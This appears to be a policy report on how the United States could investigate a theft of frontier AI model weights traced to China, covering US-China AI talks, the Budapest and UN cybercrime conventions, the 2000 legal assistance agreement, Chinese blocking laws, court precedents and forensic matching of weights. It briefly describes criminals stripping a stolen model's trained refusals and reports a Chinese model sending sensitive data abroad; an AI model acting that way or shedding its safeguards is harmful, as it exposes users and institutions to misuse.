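China's foreign ministry called Kratsios's accusation groundless. Beijing says Chinese companies developed their models themselves and that Washington uses such claims to hold them back. Its commerce ministry responded similarly in October, when the United States sanctioned firms connected to Linwei Ding. In November the foreign ministry also used "groundless" and "a smear" to describe reports that Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had had an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets had been compromised.

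The two presidents have mostly kept these disputes out of their AI talks. Bessent said that the allegations about Huang did not come up in the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Avoiding the disputes helps the talks survive, but it is a bad sign for anyone hoping to report a theft through them, because a stolen American model that turns up in China would bring the disputes back into the talks. Xi can also answer complaints about hacking by talking about American attacks on China, as he did when Trump raised cybersecurity in Beijing in May. Trump told reporters afterwards, "what they do, we do too."

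Stolen weights would benefit Chinese companies in much the same way as distillation, and the temptation to use them could be strong for a model like Mythos. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. No Chinese institution belongs to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix their own vulnerabilities. If Chinese police seized a server with the Mythos weights on it, the Chinese state would have a model that the United States had refused to let it use, and the FBI could not check that the state had deleted every copy.

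### Do the two states share an interest?

The best argument for cooperation is that criminals can attack either country with the same model. A gang with Mythos could look for flaws in a Chinese bank's software as easily as in an American one's, and Chinese banks have had no access to Mythos to find those flaws first. Beijing also has political concerns. China's spy chief warned in September that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare against the government, according to Brown. Criminals who removed a stolen model's trained refusals could use it to write political propaganda as readily as scam messages.

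Bessent thinks China has become more concerned. He told Axios that Chinese officials hadn't realised how powerful their country's own open models were, and that an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had helped change their minds. As a negotiator, Bessent has an interest in showing progress, and Chinese officials have not confirmed his account.

US senators have differed on whether to hold AI talks with China. James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that the two leading countries needed some agreement on parameters, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks. Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft.

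Some of the sceptics' best evidence also comes from Bessent. In May he said he didn't think there would be any talks on AI if China were ahead, and he called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance". After Shenzhen he described that lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said hackers were using in cyberattacks. If the lead matters that much, China gains when an American laboratory loses its weights to a Chinese buyer, even if a criminal made the sale. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, who describes the American aim as managing risks together while Washington keeps its advantage. Chinese officials who agree with him have little reason to protect that advantage without getting something in return.

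China would also get less from a promise of mutual help. Almost all of its models are open, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, so it has few secret weights for criminals to steal. Criminals can already download those models, which Bessent puts at 80% or 90% of the power of American ones. A stolen American model would give them only the remaining difference, which weakens the argument that both countries face a common danger. That difference probably matters little for writing scam messages, but it may matter more with a model like Mythos, which alarmed governments because it could find flaws that people and earlier models had missed.

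Cui cites fentanyl as proof that the two countries can cooperate when their interests coincide. But fentanyl kills far more people in the United States than in China, and Beijing has generally helped when it wanted better relations or lower tariffs, so the case may not show a shared interest in stopping the drug. China could help with stolen weights for the same reasons, even if it did not think the theft endangered it. Its help would then depend on what else it was negotiating with Washington at the time, and on who had the weights.

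## Using a cybercrime treaty: the Budapest Convention and the UN Convention against Cybercrime

A treaty could oblige Chinese police to help with a case of weight theft regardless of what else Beijing was negotiating with Washington, but as of December 2026, neither of the two main cybercrime treaties binds both countries. The United States belongs to the older one, the Budapest Convention, which China rejects. China has signed the newer one, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, but the United States hasn't, and too few countries have ratified it for it to take effect.

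### What the Budapest Convention gives its members

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted the Budapest Convention in November 2001 and opened it for signature in Budapest that month. The United States ratified it in 2006, and about 80 countries now belong, including Japan, Australia and Brazil. Members must criminalise a common list of acts, such as hacking, dealing in hacking tools and infringing copyright, according to *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*, a guide by the Swiss-based technology policy service Digital Watch. Hacking into an AI lab is therefore a crime in every member country, which makes dual criminality easy to show.

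Members must also be able to quickly order a company to preserve data, and they can ask each other to do so. The country that receives such a request must keep the data for at least 60 days while the other prepares a formal request to see it. Each member runs a contact point that is available 24 hours a day.

Suppose a hacker in Chengdu copies a model from an American lab, sends it to a rented server in Frankfurt and then moves it to one in Hangzhou. Germany is a member of the Budapest Convention, so the FBI can call the German contact the same night, ask for the Frankfurt server's data to be preserved, and get enough traffic records to see where the file went next. The FBI can't use the convention to get data from the Hangzhou server because China isn't a member.

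Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention lets police in one member country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, if someone with the legal authority to disclose the data voluntarily agrees. For example, a gang member arrested in California might log in to his rented server in Frankfurt and let the FBI copy his messages and payment records. Germany consented to this in advance when it joined the treaty, but China has not joined and so has not consented to the FBI copying data this way from a server in Hangzhou.

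### Why China rejects it

Chinese delegates at UN meetings have long described the Budapest Convention as a regional treaty that a small group of countries wrote for themselves. The Council of Europe's members negotiated it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa; China did not take part. EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, notes that China is neither a party nor an observer, and that it consistently backed Russia's attempts to start a UN treaty instead.

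The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) makes a similar complaint without naming either treaty. It argues that "international governance should not be replaced by small-circle governance" and calls on countries to respect one another's digital sovereignty.

China stated its position on data abroad more precisely in its Global Initiative on Data Security, launched in September 2020. Under the initiative, governments should not obtain data in another country through companies or individuals without that country's permission, and police who need such data should ask for judicial assistance. This rules out obtaining data under Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention, which does not require the other country's permission.

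The complaint about a small circle is weaker than it used to be, since Ghana, Colombia, Peru and many other countries outside Europe have joined. But a country that is outside the Council of Europe and did not help draft the treaty can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it. China would need American approval, and would have to accept a text it did not help write. The objection to Article 32(b) is harder to overcome, because Beijing believes the state decides whether data leaves the country, so the consent of a suspect or a hosting company isn't enough.

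### How the UN Convention would classify a weight theft

Russia and 17 co-sponsors proposed a UN treaty in 2019, and the General Assembly adopted one without a vote on December 24, 2024. The final text, printed in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), has no counterpart to the Budapest Convention's Article 32(b). Article 5 of the UN text bars any party from exercising powers in another country that the other country's law reserves for its own authorities. This removes China's main legal objection, and it means the FBI could not use the convention to get data from a Chinese server without Chinese officials' help.

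Article 7 of the UN convention requires each party to make it a crime to access a computer system "without right". The Council of Europe's side-by-side comparison, *Provisions of the draft UN treaty*, shows that the wording is almost the same as in the Budapest Convention. A hacker who breaks into a lab's computers and copies the weights would clearly be guilty. An employee who copies them with his own valid login is a harder case. Article 7 covers access to "any part" of a system, but each country decides when an employee has exceeded his rights, and American courts are more lenient on this point than Chinese courts.

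Countries can also narrow the offence of illegal access. Azerbaijan has declared that it will punish only people who breach security measures to obtain data or for another dishonest or criminal purpose, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Under such a rule, a thief who found the weights on a server the lab had left unprotected might escape that charge.

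Article 13 of the UN convention, on theft or fraud by computer, would be hard to apply to stolen weights. Its definition of property includes intangible assets, which should cover weights, but the offence requires someone to suffer a "loss of property", and the lab still has the file after the theft. Prosecutors would have to argue that the lab lost the value of being the only owner. They would also have to show that the thief caused the loss by entering or altering data, interfering with a system, or deceiving someone, and that he wanted money or other property. The negotiators deliberately kept that last test narrow. According to the chair's notes in the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Explanatory notes on the Updated draft text of the convention* (2024), adding "criminal intent" might have widened the offence by accident. An activist who posted the weights online for free would probably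 not be guilty under Article 13, though he could still be guilty of illegal access.

Two other articles cover people who did not hack the lab themselves. Article 11 applies to anyone who sells a password or other login data intending that a buyer use it for hacking, which would include the broker who sold the thieves their login data. Article 17, on laundering, requires parties, subject to the basic concepts of their legal systems, to punish people who acquire, possess or use property that they knew was the proceeds of crime when they received it. If a court accepts that stolen weights are proceeds, a buyer in Shenzhen who knew this when he received them would be guilty even if he took no part in the hack, and so would someone who knowingly accepted the file as a gift and ran it. Courts may infer this knowledge from the circumstances, as they can under Chinese law.

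A company that bought the weights would be liable too, but Article 18 lets a country choose civil or administrative penalties instead of criminal ones. If the buyer were a Chinese AI developer, China could meet its obligation by imposing a fine large enough to deter others.

The convention has no offence of stealing trade secrets. This makes little difference when the thief is a hacker, but if the thief is an insider who stayed within his access rights, the copying and any later sale may not match any of the convention's offences. In that case, the FBI would have to rely on the rule for "serious crime".

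### The four-year threshold

The UN convention requires countries to help each other with electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if it isn't on the convention's list of offences. The FBI could seek help with illegal access and the other listed offences regardless of the penalty, so the threshold would matter mostly for trade-secret theft, which isn't listed.

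The American offence easily meets the four-year threshold, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Article 219, China's main trade-secret offence, is less clear because only its higher sentencing tier exceeds four years. If the whole article counts as one offence, every case qualifies. If each tier counts separately, a case qualifies only if the loss or gain reaches 3 million yuan, a little over $400,000. The licence fee for a frontier model would be far above that. China's separate offence of supplying trade secrets to foreigners qualifies on either reading, because even its lower tier carries up to five years.

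The definition doesn't settle whose law counts when the two countries' penalties differ. The natural reading is that a request should meet the threshold under the law of the country investigating the crime, and the other country can then check whether the act is a crime there at all. An American request would then meet the threshold even if China regarded the theft as minor. A careful request would still state the loss in yuan, so that a Chinese official who read the rule differently would have no reason to reject it.

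The 2000 UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, already in force between the two countries, uses the same four-year test. It applies only if the crime crosses borders and involves an organised group of at least three people seeking a financial or other material benefit. A gang operating from China that hacked a US lab to sell its model weights would usually qualify, but a lone insider would not. The convention therefore gives the FBI another legal basis for asking China to help against such a gang. It has no rules for preserving data quickly.

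### Evidence, urgent requests and suspects

The UN Convention would help most in the first days after a theft. Each party would have to name a contact, available around the clock, to help preserve data, give technical advice and locate suspects. In June 2016 the two governments discussed connecting through a similar list of contacts, but no decision was recorded. As in the Budapest Convention, a country that agreed to preserve data would have to keep it for at least 60 days. It generally couldn't require dual criminality before preserving the data, at least for the offences on the convention's list.

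Chinese police would also need legal powers to act on what they found. Article 28 requires each party to let its authorities search computers, copy data, and remove it or make it inaccessible, so police could take stolen weights off a server after copying the evidence. Article 27 requires each party to let its authorities order people and companies to hand over stored data. Each country's police can use these powers only on their own territory, so the FBI could not use them in China.

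The contacts can also arrange for another country to supply data in an emergency, but the convention limits emergencies to a "significant and imminent risk to the life or safety" of a person. Offering a stolen model for sale would probably not qualify, even if the model could help people build weapons. Police would need evidence that someone was about to use it to hurt people.

Joining the convention would change much less for formal evidence. Countries that already have a bilateral treaty on legal assistance keep using its procedures unless they agree to use the convention's, so the 2000 Agreement would still govern most American requests to China. The convention's own rules on refusal are also loose. A country may refuse if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests, though it has to give reasons. It may refuse a preservation request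 on the same grounds. Chinese officials who wanted to keep the FBI away from a server holding frontier weights could easily call the request a security matter.

The convention probably wouldn't produce an extradition either. Parties that have no extradition treaty with each other may treat the convention as one, but they don't have to. Azerbaijan has said it will, and Vietnam will do so only with countries that do the same. The United States declined a similar option under the organised crime convention and would probably decline it again, since Americans accused of crimes in China could otherwise face extradition there.

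If a country refuses to extradite someone only because he is its citizen, Article 37 of the UN Convention obliges it to pass the case to its own prosecutors when the other country asks. China never extradites its citizens, so the article could require it to consider prosecuting a Chinese hacker. But China could avoid the obligation by giving another reason for the refusal, and its prosecutors could still decide not to charge him.

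Disputes over the UN Convention against Cybercrime would be hard to settle in court. Article 63 would let a party take an unresolved dispute to the International Court of Justice, but all three countries that have ratified the convention so far have opted out. China and the United States both opted out of the equivalent rule in the UN convention on organised crime.

### Critics and supporters

Critics object that the convention gives too much help to governments that treat dissent as a crime. Because the four-year threshold depends only on the sentence, a country that jails journalists for five years could use a treaty meant for fighting hackers to ask other countries for the journalists' emails. In notes included in UNODC's document, the chair acknowledged concern about the "unprecedented wide scope" of the rule, which, unlike the organised crime convention, does not require the involvement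 of a group seeking gain.

The chair proposed Article 6(2) as a remedy. Under that paragraph, nothing in the convention permits governments to suppress human rights, including freedom of expression and peaceful assembly. In August 2024, Iran forced a vote on deleting it. The proposal failed by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024). Russia and India voted to delete the paragraph, the United States voted to keep it and China abstained. A country may also refuse a request for help if it has good reason to think the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions or religion.

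These protections depend on the officials who receive the request. An American prosecutor could refuse to send Beijing a dissident's messages, but a government friendly with Beijing might send them. Article 24 requires safeguards such as proportionality, but it leaves the details to each country's law and requires independent review only "as appropriate". The evidence powers are also broad. Article 28 lets police order anyone who knows how a system works to provide the information needed to search it. Article 30 requires countries to give their authorities the power to intercept messages in cases of serious crime, and governments can make companies keep the interception secret.

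Security researchers worry that Article 7 of the UN convention could criminalise their work. They look for flaws by breaking into systems, and the article doesn't require a dishonest motive unless a country chooses to add one. Article 11 exempts authorised testing, but Article 7 has no such exemption. If the treaty made researchers more cautious, AI labs would learn about fewer of the weaknesses that a thief could use to reach their model weights.

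Supporters of the UN convention emphasise its value to countries that have little means of fighting cybercrime alone. At the signing ceremony in Hanoi, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that no country would be left defenceless, whatever its level of development. Observador's *Mais de 60 países assinam Convenção da ONU contra o Cibercrime* (2025) reports that Ghada Waly, then head of UNODC, called the convention an essential tool against organised crime. Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam promotes global participation in UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2026) reports that Chu Tuấn Đức, a Vietnamese foreign ministry official, pointed to training and technical assistance. Much of Southeast Asia's online fraud comes from countries with weak police forces, and criminals could just as easily rent servers there to hold stolen weights.

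Supporters and critics of the treaty both have a good case, but they are mostly arguing about different requests. The supporters' case is strongest for theft by hacking, which almost every government already punishes and for which a round-the-clock contact would save time. The critics' case is strongest for serious crimes outside the treaty's list. A narrower treaty could have covered hacking and left out those other crimes, but it would have lost the easiest route to evidence about insiders. The discretion in the refusal clauses that would let an American official protect a Chinese dissident would also let a Chinese official protect a hacker who worked for the state.

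### Who has joined, and the December deadline

By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime, including Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two-thirds of the European Union's members, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The United States had not. Only three countries had ratified the convention, which takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification.

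China signed the UN convention on October 25, 2025, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. Qatar ratified in February 2026 and Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, and no other state had ratified by December, according to Propp's count. As a signatory, China should not act to defeat the convention's purpose, but it doesn't yet have to run a contact point or answer requests.

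Hopes for a quick start have faded. In May, Carl Thayer, an emeritus professor in Australia, thought the convention might reach 40 ratifications before signing closed at the end of 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight*. Stephen Nagy, a professor in Japan, told the same outlet that some countries might wait to see what the major powers did, which fits the evidence so far better than Thayer's view.

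The UN convention closes for signature on December 31, 2026. The United States could still join after that by accession, which combines signing and ratifying in one step. A president can sign a treaty alone but needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify or accede. From January 2027, Trump or a successor could no longer signal support with a signature and leave the Senate vote for later. The deadline makes no direct difference for a theft of model weights in 2027, because the convention will almost certainly not be in force by then.

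### The quarrel over a protocol

Governments are already arguing about what to add to the UN convention. When adopting it, the General Assembly also told the negotiating committee to draft a supplementary protocol, a further treaty that countries could join separately, covering what UNODC calls "additional criminal offences as appropriate". The committee is due to meet in January 2027 to consider whether to negotiate one.

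Russia submitted a draft in June 2026 and China sent proposals in August. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that China wants new offences on terrorism, extortion, prohibited goods, online gambling and intellectual property. China's proposals would also criminalise intentionally spreading false information using AI. Companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services might be liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using their services.

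Russia's draft covers even more, including extremism, public disorder, statements about history, and the criminal use of AI. It also has a catch-all clause for other intentional unlawful acts committed by computer that cause substantial harm. Propp sees the January meeting as another opportunity for Russia to try to control information.

The United States replied that a protocol is premature because the convention is untested and not yet in force, and that governments should first decide whether they need one, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. European governments are more willing to discuss a protocol, but want a narrow text. The EU asked for evidence of a gap and for clearly defined offences that are specific to computers. Britain wants proof that the convention falls short and that no other treaty fills the gap. Norway opposes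 new offences where the use of a computer doesn't materially change the crime. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador want to go ahead more cautiously than Russia, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*.

Whether China's intellectual-property offence would cover weights depends on how China defined intellectual property. Chinese criminal law groups trade-secret theft with copyright and trademark crimes, so an offence based on it would protect the weights of a closed model. An offence limited to copyright, like the one in the Budapest Convention, might not, because it is unsettled whether anyone owns the copyright in weights. An automated training process produces them, and copyright usually requires a human author. Anjum and Abdalla's summary doesn't mention trade secrets.

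If the offence covered model weights, it would fill a gap by requiring every party to the protocol to punish an insider who copies weights with a valid login. It might also cover the buyer and the seller. China's proposal on service providers could reach a company that rented out servers for a stolen model and ignored obvious signs of what it was hosting. China's own trade-secret law, by contrast, requires proof of actual knowledge.

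The United States has complained about Chinese theft of intellectual property for decades, and China is now offering an international offence that might cover some of it. But accepting the whole package would then be awkward, because it would also make it a crime to spread false information with AI, and American courts would probably strike that down in many cases as a breach of free speech. The United States could ask for the first offence separately, or for a simple rule against stealing trade secrets by computer. Norway's test would be an obstacle because stealing a secret is a crime with or without a computer, though copying hundreds of gigabytes of weights is hardly possible without one.

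There is plenty of time to bargain over a protocol, because the UN convention has three ratifications and needs 60 parties before the conference of its parties can consider adopting one.

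## Getting evidence out of China: the 2000 Agreement and China's blocking laws

Neither cybercrime treaty gives American prosecutors a way to get a Chinese server's records into court, so they would normally ask for them under the 2000 Agreement. China suspended legal assistance in August 2022 and has not publicly announced resuming it. Resumption might not help much, because cooperation was poor before the suspension. Chinese law also forbids companies to supply the same evidence without official approval.

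### Sending a request

The FBI cannot send a formal request itself. The Agreement, printed in "The World and Japan" Database's *Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2000), gives each country a single "Central Authority", the attorney general for the United States and the Ministry of Justice for China. An agent working on a weight theft would write up the case with a federal prosecutor, and the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs would send the request to Beijing. The Ministry of Justice checks the request and passes it to the authority that will carry it out, probably the MPS in a hacking case. The MPS may then give the work to a provincial branch.

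The request has to name the investigating agency, summarise the facts, cite the offences and their penalties, and explain what evidence the prosecutors want, why, and by when. It also needs a Chinese translation. A request for a search should describe the place precisely. In a weight-theft case, this means giving the server's IP address and the exact time, with time zone, when the thief used it, because hosting companies reassign addresses among customers. In an emergency, China may accept a request in another form, such as an email, if the Americans confirm it in writing within 15 days.

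Under the 2000 Agreement, China can supply records, take statements, search premises, and freeze or seize evidence. American investigators may attend the questioning of a witness and ask their own questions, within limits set by Chinese law. China should also certify the evidence in whatever form American courts require, if its own law allows. US law lets prosecutors use a foreign company's business records, such as login records, if an employee certifies how the company made and kept them. The employee wouldn't have to travel to the United States to testify.

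Getting a witness to the United States is harder. China only has to invite him, and he can refuse without penalty. A prisoner can travel to testify if he and both governments agree, and the United States must send him back. China has reason to care about his return. In the "Goldfish case" of 1988, in which smugglers hid heroin inside dead ornamental fish, China sent a suspect to the United States as a witness and the US government later granted him asylum, according to Fulcrum's *Sino-US Action Against Drugs Keeps Functional Cooperation High*.

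The Agreement gives defendants no rights of their own, so a defendant who needs evidence from China depends on prosecutors to request it. Robinson's *Memorandum and Order* records that in September 2021 the government asked China to let lawyers question four potential defence witnesses in the case of Feng Tao, a chemistry professor in Kansas accused of hiding his links to a Chinese university. The judge was still dealing with the request the following March. A defendant in a weight-theft trial who claimed that someone else had used his server in China could face a similar wait.

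### China's grounds for refusing

China may refuse a request if the conduct would not be a crime under its law, if the offence is political or purely military, or if it considers the request politically motivated. It may also refuse on the broad grounds the UN Convention allows, such as sovereignty and security, and on one the Agreement adds, "important public policy".

China can also refuse to help with an American prosecution if a Chinese court has already given a final judgment on the same suspect for the same offence. A quick conviction in China could therefore prevent American prosecutors from getting the evidence.

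Before refusing a request, China must discuss whether it could help on certain conditions, and it must explain any refusal. It can also postpone its help to protect its own investigation. The two governments can settle disputes only through diplomacy, so the Justice Department has no way to penalise China for refusing, as Davis Polk's *What Chinese Banks and Companies Should Know About DOJ Overseas* (2018) points out.

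### How China has answered

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reviewed how China handles foreign requests for legal assistance in *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the People's Republic of China* (2019). China's Ministry of Justice received 1,228 such requests from all countries between 2012 and 2016, and the yearly number rose from 183 to 301. Officials could take up to five weeks to check a request before anyone acted on it, although they could clear an urgent one in days. Some countries praised China's help, while others complained of delays and unanswered requests for which China gave no valid explanation. FATF suggested that Chinese officials start work on a request while they were still deciding whether to grant it. In a weight-theft case, starting early could keep logs from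 being lost.

The best figures on American requests come from *In re Sealed Case* (Tatel 2019), a federal appeals court opinion about Chinese banks. It reports that the United States had asked for bank records under the Agreement 50 times in about a decade. China produced no relevant records for 35 of these requests, and the Justice Department found most of the other 15 answers inadequate or late. China had answered at most one of the ten requests from the most recent two years. In one case it sent nothing even though the Americans had warned that a trial was approaching.

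These figures come from a Justice Department official, at a time when the department was trying to convince a court that the Agreement did not work. They cover only bank records, and some of the requests concerned North Korea, a subject on which Beijing had its own reasons to withhold information. China's Ministry of Justice told the court that it had given effective help in many cases, and the Justice Department conceded that some of the bank records had satisfied its prosecutors. There appear to be no published figures for server logs. *The Past, Present, and Future of United States-China Mutual Legal Assistance* (Scolaro, 2019) attributes the shortage of research to the small number of notable cases and to how little the governments disclose. Still, if 70% of requests for bank records produced nothing, a prosecutor should not build a case that depends on China's answer.

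China can be very helpful when it wants the same result as the United States. FATF describes a Chinese official, "Q", who fled abroad in 2011 after allegedly embezzling public money. American prosecutors charged him and his ex-wife with money laundering and immigration fraud. Intelligence and evidence from Chinese police helped the Americans confirm that most of the property they planned to seize had been bought with embezzled money. Chinese investigators can therefore produce financial evidence that American prosecutors can use, but in a weight-theft case they would need a comparable reason to do so.

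A slow answer doesn't always end a prosecution, because a US judge can suspend the time limit for bringing charges for up to three years while an official request for foreign evidence is pending. But the suspension doesn't help if the hosting company deletes its logs in the meantime.

### The blocking laws

Since 2018 China has passed a series of blocking laws, which forbid people and companies to give evidence or data to foreign authorities without official approval. The first was the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of October 2018. Article 4 bases legal assistance on "equality and reciprocity", in China Daily's translation, *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (2018). It prohibits anyone in China from giving foreign countries evidence or help covered by the law unless the competent Chinese authority approves. It also bars foreign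 investigators from doing such work in China themselves. The competent authorities include the MPS, the national prosecution office and the MSS, depending on the case.

Two 2021 laws added fines. Article 36 of the Data Security Law and Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law require a company to get approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign court or police force. Article 36 covers all data, while Article 41 covers only personal information. Neither article names the office that gives approval. In a criminal case, a company would normally wait for the United States to make a request under the Agreement and for Chinese officials to order it to produce the records.

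| Rule | What it forbids without approval | Fines for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial Assistance Law (2018), Article 4 | Giving evidence or help in a criminal case to a foreign country | None in the law itself |
| Data Security Law (2021), Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts | 100,000 to 1 million yuan; 1 to 5 million if the consequences are serious |
| Personal Information Protection Law (2021), Article 41 | Giving personal information stored in China to foreign police or courts | Up to 1 million yuan; in serious cases up to 50 million (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

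Both 2021 laws also let officials fine the managers responsible and, in serious cases, shut down the business. These penalties would frighten a small hosting company far more than a large bank.

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Decree 835, whose 20 articles target what Beijing calls improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) gives the official definition as foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or the legitimate rights of its citizens and organisations. According to CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), officials can order companies not to comply with such measures and can put offenders on a "Malicious Entity List", and injured parties can sue for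 damages. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* reports that China's commerce ministry has since issued a first blocking order, against American sanctions.

Zheng, Ying and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, list foreign court orders among the conflicts the decree addresses. An American subpoena for server logs is not automatically an improper measure under the decree, however. The European Chamber of Commerce in China objected to the decree's "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion", according to SCMP's *How China is reinforcing its legal shield against foreign pressure*. If the FBI served a subpoena on a Chinese cloud company over a well-publicised theft, Beijing could use the decree to forbid the company to answer, even if it had been willing to seek approval.

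### What a Chinese company can hand over

Suppose a thief stores stolen weights on a rented server in Hangzhou, advertises them on a Chinese online marketplace and collects payment through a Chinese payment company. All three businesses hold useful records in China. Any of them that answered a US subpoena directly would break the Data Security Law, and probably the other two laws, since the records would include names and phone numbers. Their lawyers would tell them to refuse and refer the FBI to the Ministry of Justice.

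The two laws of 2021 cover data stored in China, but large Chinese cloud companies also run data centres in places like Virginia and Frankfurt. American prosecutors can get a warrant for a server in Virginia, whoever owns it. However, a warrant served on Amazon or Microsoft in the United States may not reach a customer's files in mainland China, because local companies operate their cloud services there. Mainland China has also banned cryptocurrency trading since 2021, so the exchange that handled a thief's payment is probably based elsewhere, outside the scope of the two laws.

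The law is less clear for the victim's own investigators. The 2021 articles concern foreign courts and police, and a security firm working for an AI lab is neither. But if a hosting company sent the firm even a few hours of logs, knowing that the lab wanted to pass them to the FBI, Chinese officials could treat the firm as a go-between. Other Chinese laws on exporting personal information and on espionage add to the risk. In 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five local employees. It is safer for the lab to ask the host only to keep the logs and take the file down, which sends no data abroad.

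### American courts and the Chinese banks

American judges have sometimes ordered Chinese companies to hand over records even though doing so would break Chinese law. The leading criminal case concerned three banks. Bloomberg Law's *Contempt Against Chinese Banks in N.K. Sanctions Case Is Upheld* (2019) reported that they appeared to be China Merchants Bank, Bank of Communications and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, all of which had said they were not under investigation. American investigators believed a Chinese front company had used accounts at the banks to move dollars for North Korea, in breach of sanctions.

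The Justice Department sent the banks subpoenas in December 2017 without making a request under the Agreement. Two of them had American branches and received subpoenas from a grand jury, the panel that investigates serious federal crimes. The third had no American branch, so the department used the Patriot Act, which lets it demand records from a foreign bank that keeps an account with a bank in the United States. According to Cassella (2019), the department meanwhile sent two delegations to China to get answers to outstanding requests in other cases, but they did not succeed. In March 2019 Judge Beryl Howell ordered the banks to comply. When they still refused, she held them in contempt and fined each bank $50,000 a day, with the fines on hold while they appealed. The appeals court upheld her ruling in July.

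Both courts used a test based on comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries' laws. A judge weighs the importance of the documents, how specific the request is, where the information comes from, whether there is another way to get it, each country's interests, and the hardship to the company. The Justice Department conceded that the banks had acted in good faith and would break Chinese law by complying. Howell gave most weight to the American interest in stopping North Korea's nuclear programme. She also found that a request under the Agreement would probably achieve nothing, although the Chinese ministry had written to her promising to handle such a request promptly. The appeals court described the case as "a hard call" but saw no reason to overrule her.

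Prosecutors investigating a theft of frontier weights could also argue that they need specific records, and could point to the same poor history of requests. The strength of their national-security argument would depend on the model and on who had it. In 1987 the same appeals court refused to make a foreign bank break another country's secrecy law in an ordinary criminal investigation. The judges in 2019 distinguished that case because it had nothing like nuclear weapons at stake. The theft of a model that can find unknown flaws in banks' software would be closer to the North Korean case than the theft of a customer-service model would be.

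A company could also make a better hardship argument now than the banks could in 2019. Howell found that Chinese penalties for answering foreign courts were rare and small, and thought Beijing was unlikely to punish banks that it largely owned. The fines in the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law came two years later, and a private hosting company can't expect the same protection as a state-owned bank. But a judge could still reject the argument. In *Cadence Design Systems v. Syntronic* (2022), a civil case about pirated design software, a federal court in California ordered a company to bring computers from China for inspection despite its argument that the Personal Information Protection Law forbade this.

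An order is useful only against a company that has something to lose in the United States. The Patriot Act power applies to banks, so it could help to trace a payment for the weights. Congress strengthened it in January 2021 by extending it to any account at the foreign bank and by barring courts from cancelling a subpoena solely because it conflicts with foreign secrecy law. A small Chinese host with no American branch, customers or bank account could ignore a subpoena, but a large cloud company couldn't, and would face the choice that the law firm Zhong Lun describes in *Chinese or American Punishment*.

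### What the laboratory reveals

The United States also restricts what it sends to China. If Chinese police were investigating a gang that used Gmail, Google could not lawfully give them the contents of the gang's messages. American law generally bars providers from disclosing contents to a foreign government unless its country has an agreement with Washington under the CLOUD Act of 2018. China has no such agreement, though Britain and Australia do. The MPS would have to ask the Justice Department for the messages, and the department would need a judge's warrant to get them. The FBI also has to keep grand jury material secret, so it would need a court's permission before giving a Chinese prosecutor records obtained that way.

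An AI lab has more reason to worry about what it must disclose to prove its own case. To show that the weights were a trade secret under Article 219, the lab may have to describe how it protects them, which would be useful to other hackers. The Agreement requires China to keep a request confidential if the United States asks. The country that requests evidence may use it only for the case in the request, but the Agreement doesn't similarly limit how the country that receives the request may use what it learns. Confidentiality would stop the Ministry of Justice from publishing the lab's security arrangements, but it is less clear that it would stop another part of the Chinese state from studying them.

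A single hash is enough to identify a seized file that the thieves haven't edited. If they have edited it, the lab can supply a separate hash for each of the model's thousands of blocks of numbers, since edits that remove refusals usually leave many blocks unchanged. But the list of blocks shows how the model is built, which labs normally keep secret. If the thieves compress the model by rounding its numbers, every block changes and none of the hashes will match.

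The experts would then have to compare the weights. The lab could give them a few thousand from random positions, a negligible part of a model with hundreds of billions. If the rounded weights in the seized file closely match the originals, the match can't be a coincidence. It can't be the result of distillation either, because a student model can learn to give the same answers but will have quite different weights. If the experts compared only the models' answers, the suspect could still claim that he had distilled the model. Sending Chinese experts all the original weights would be far riskier, and for Mythos it would probably also need a US export licence.

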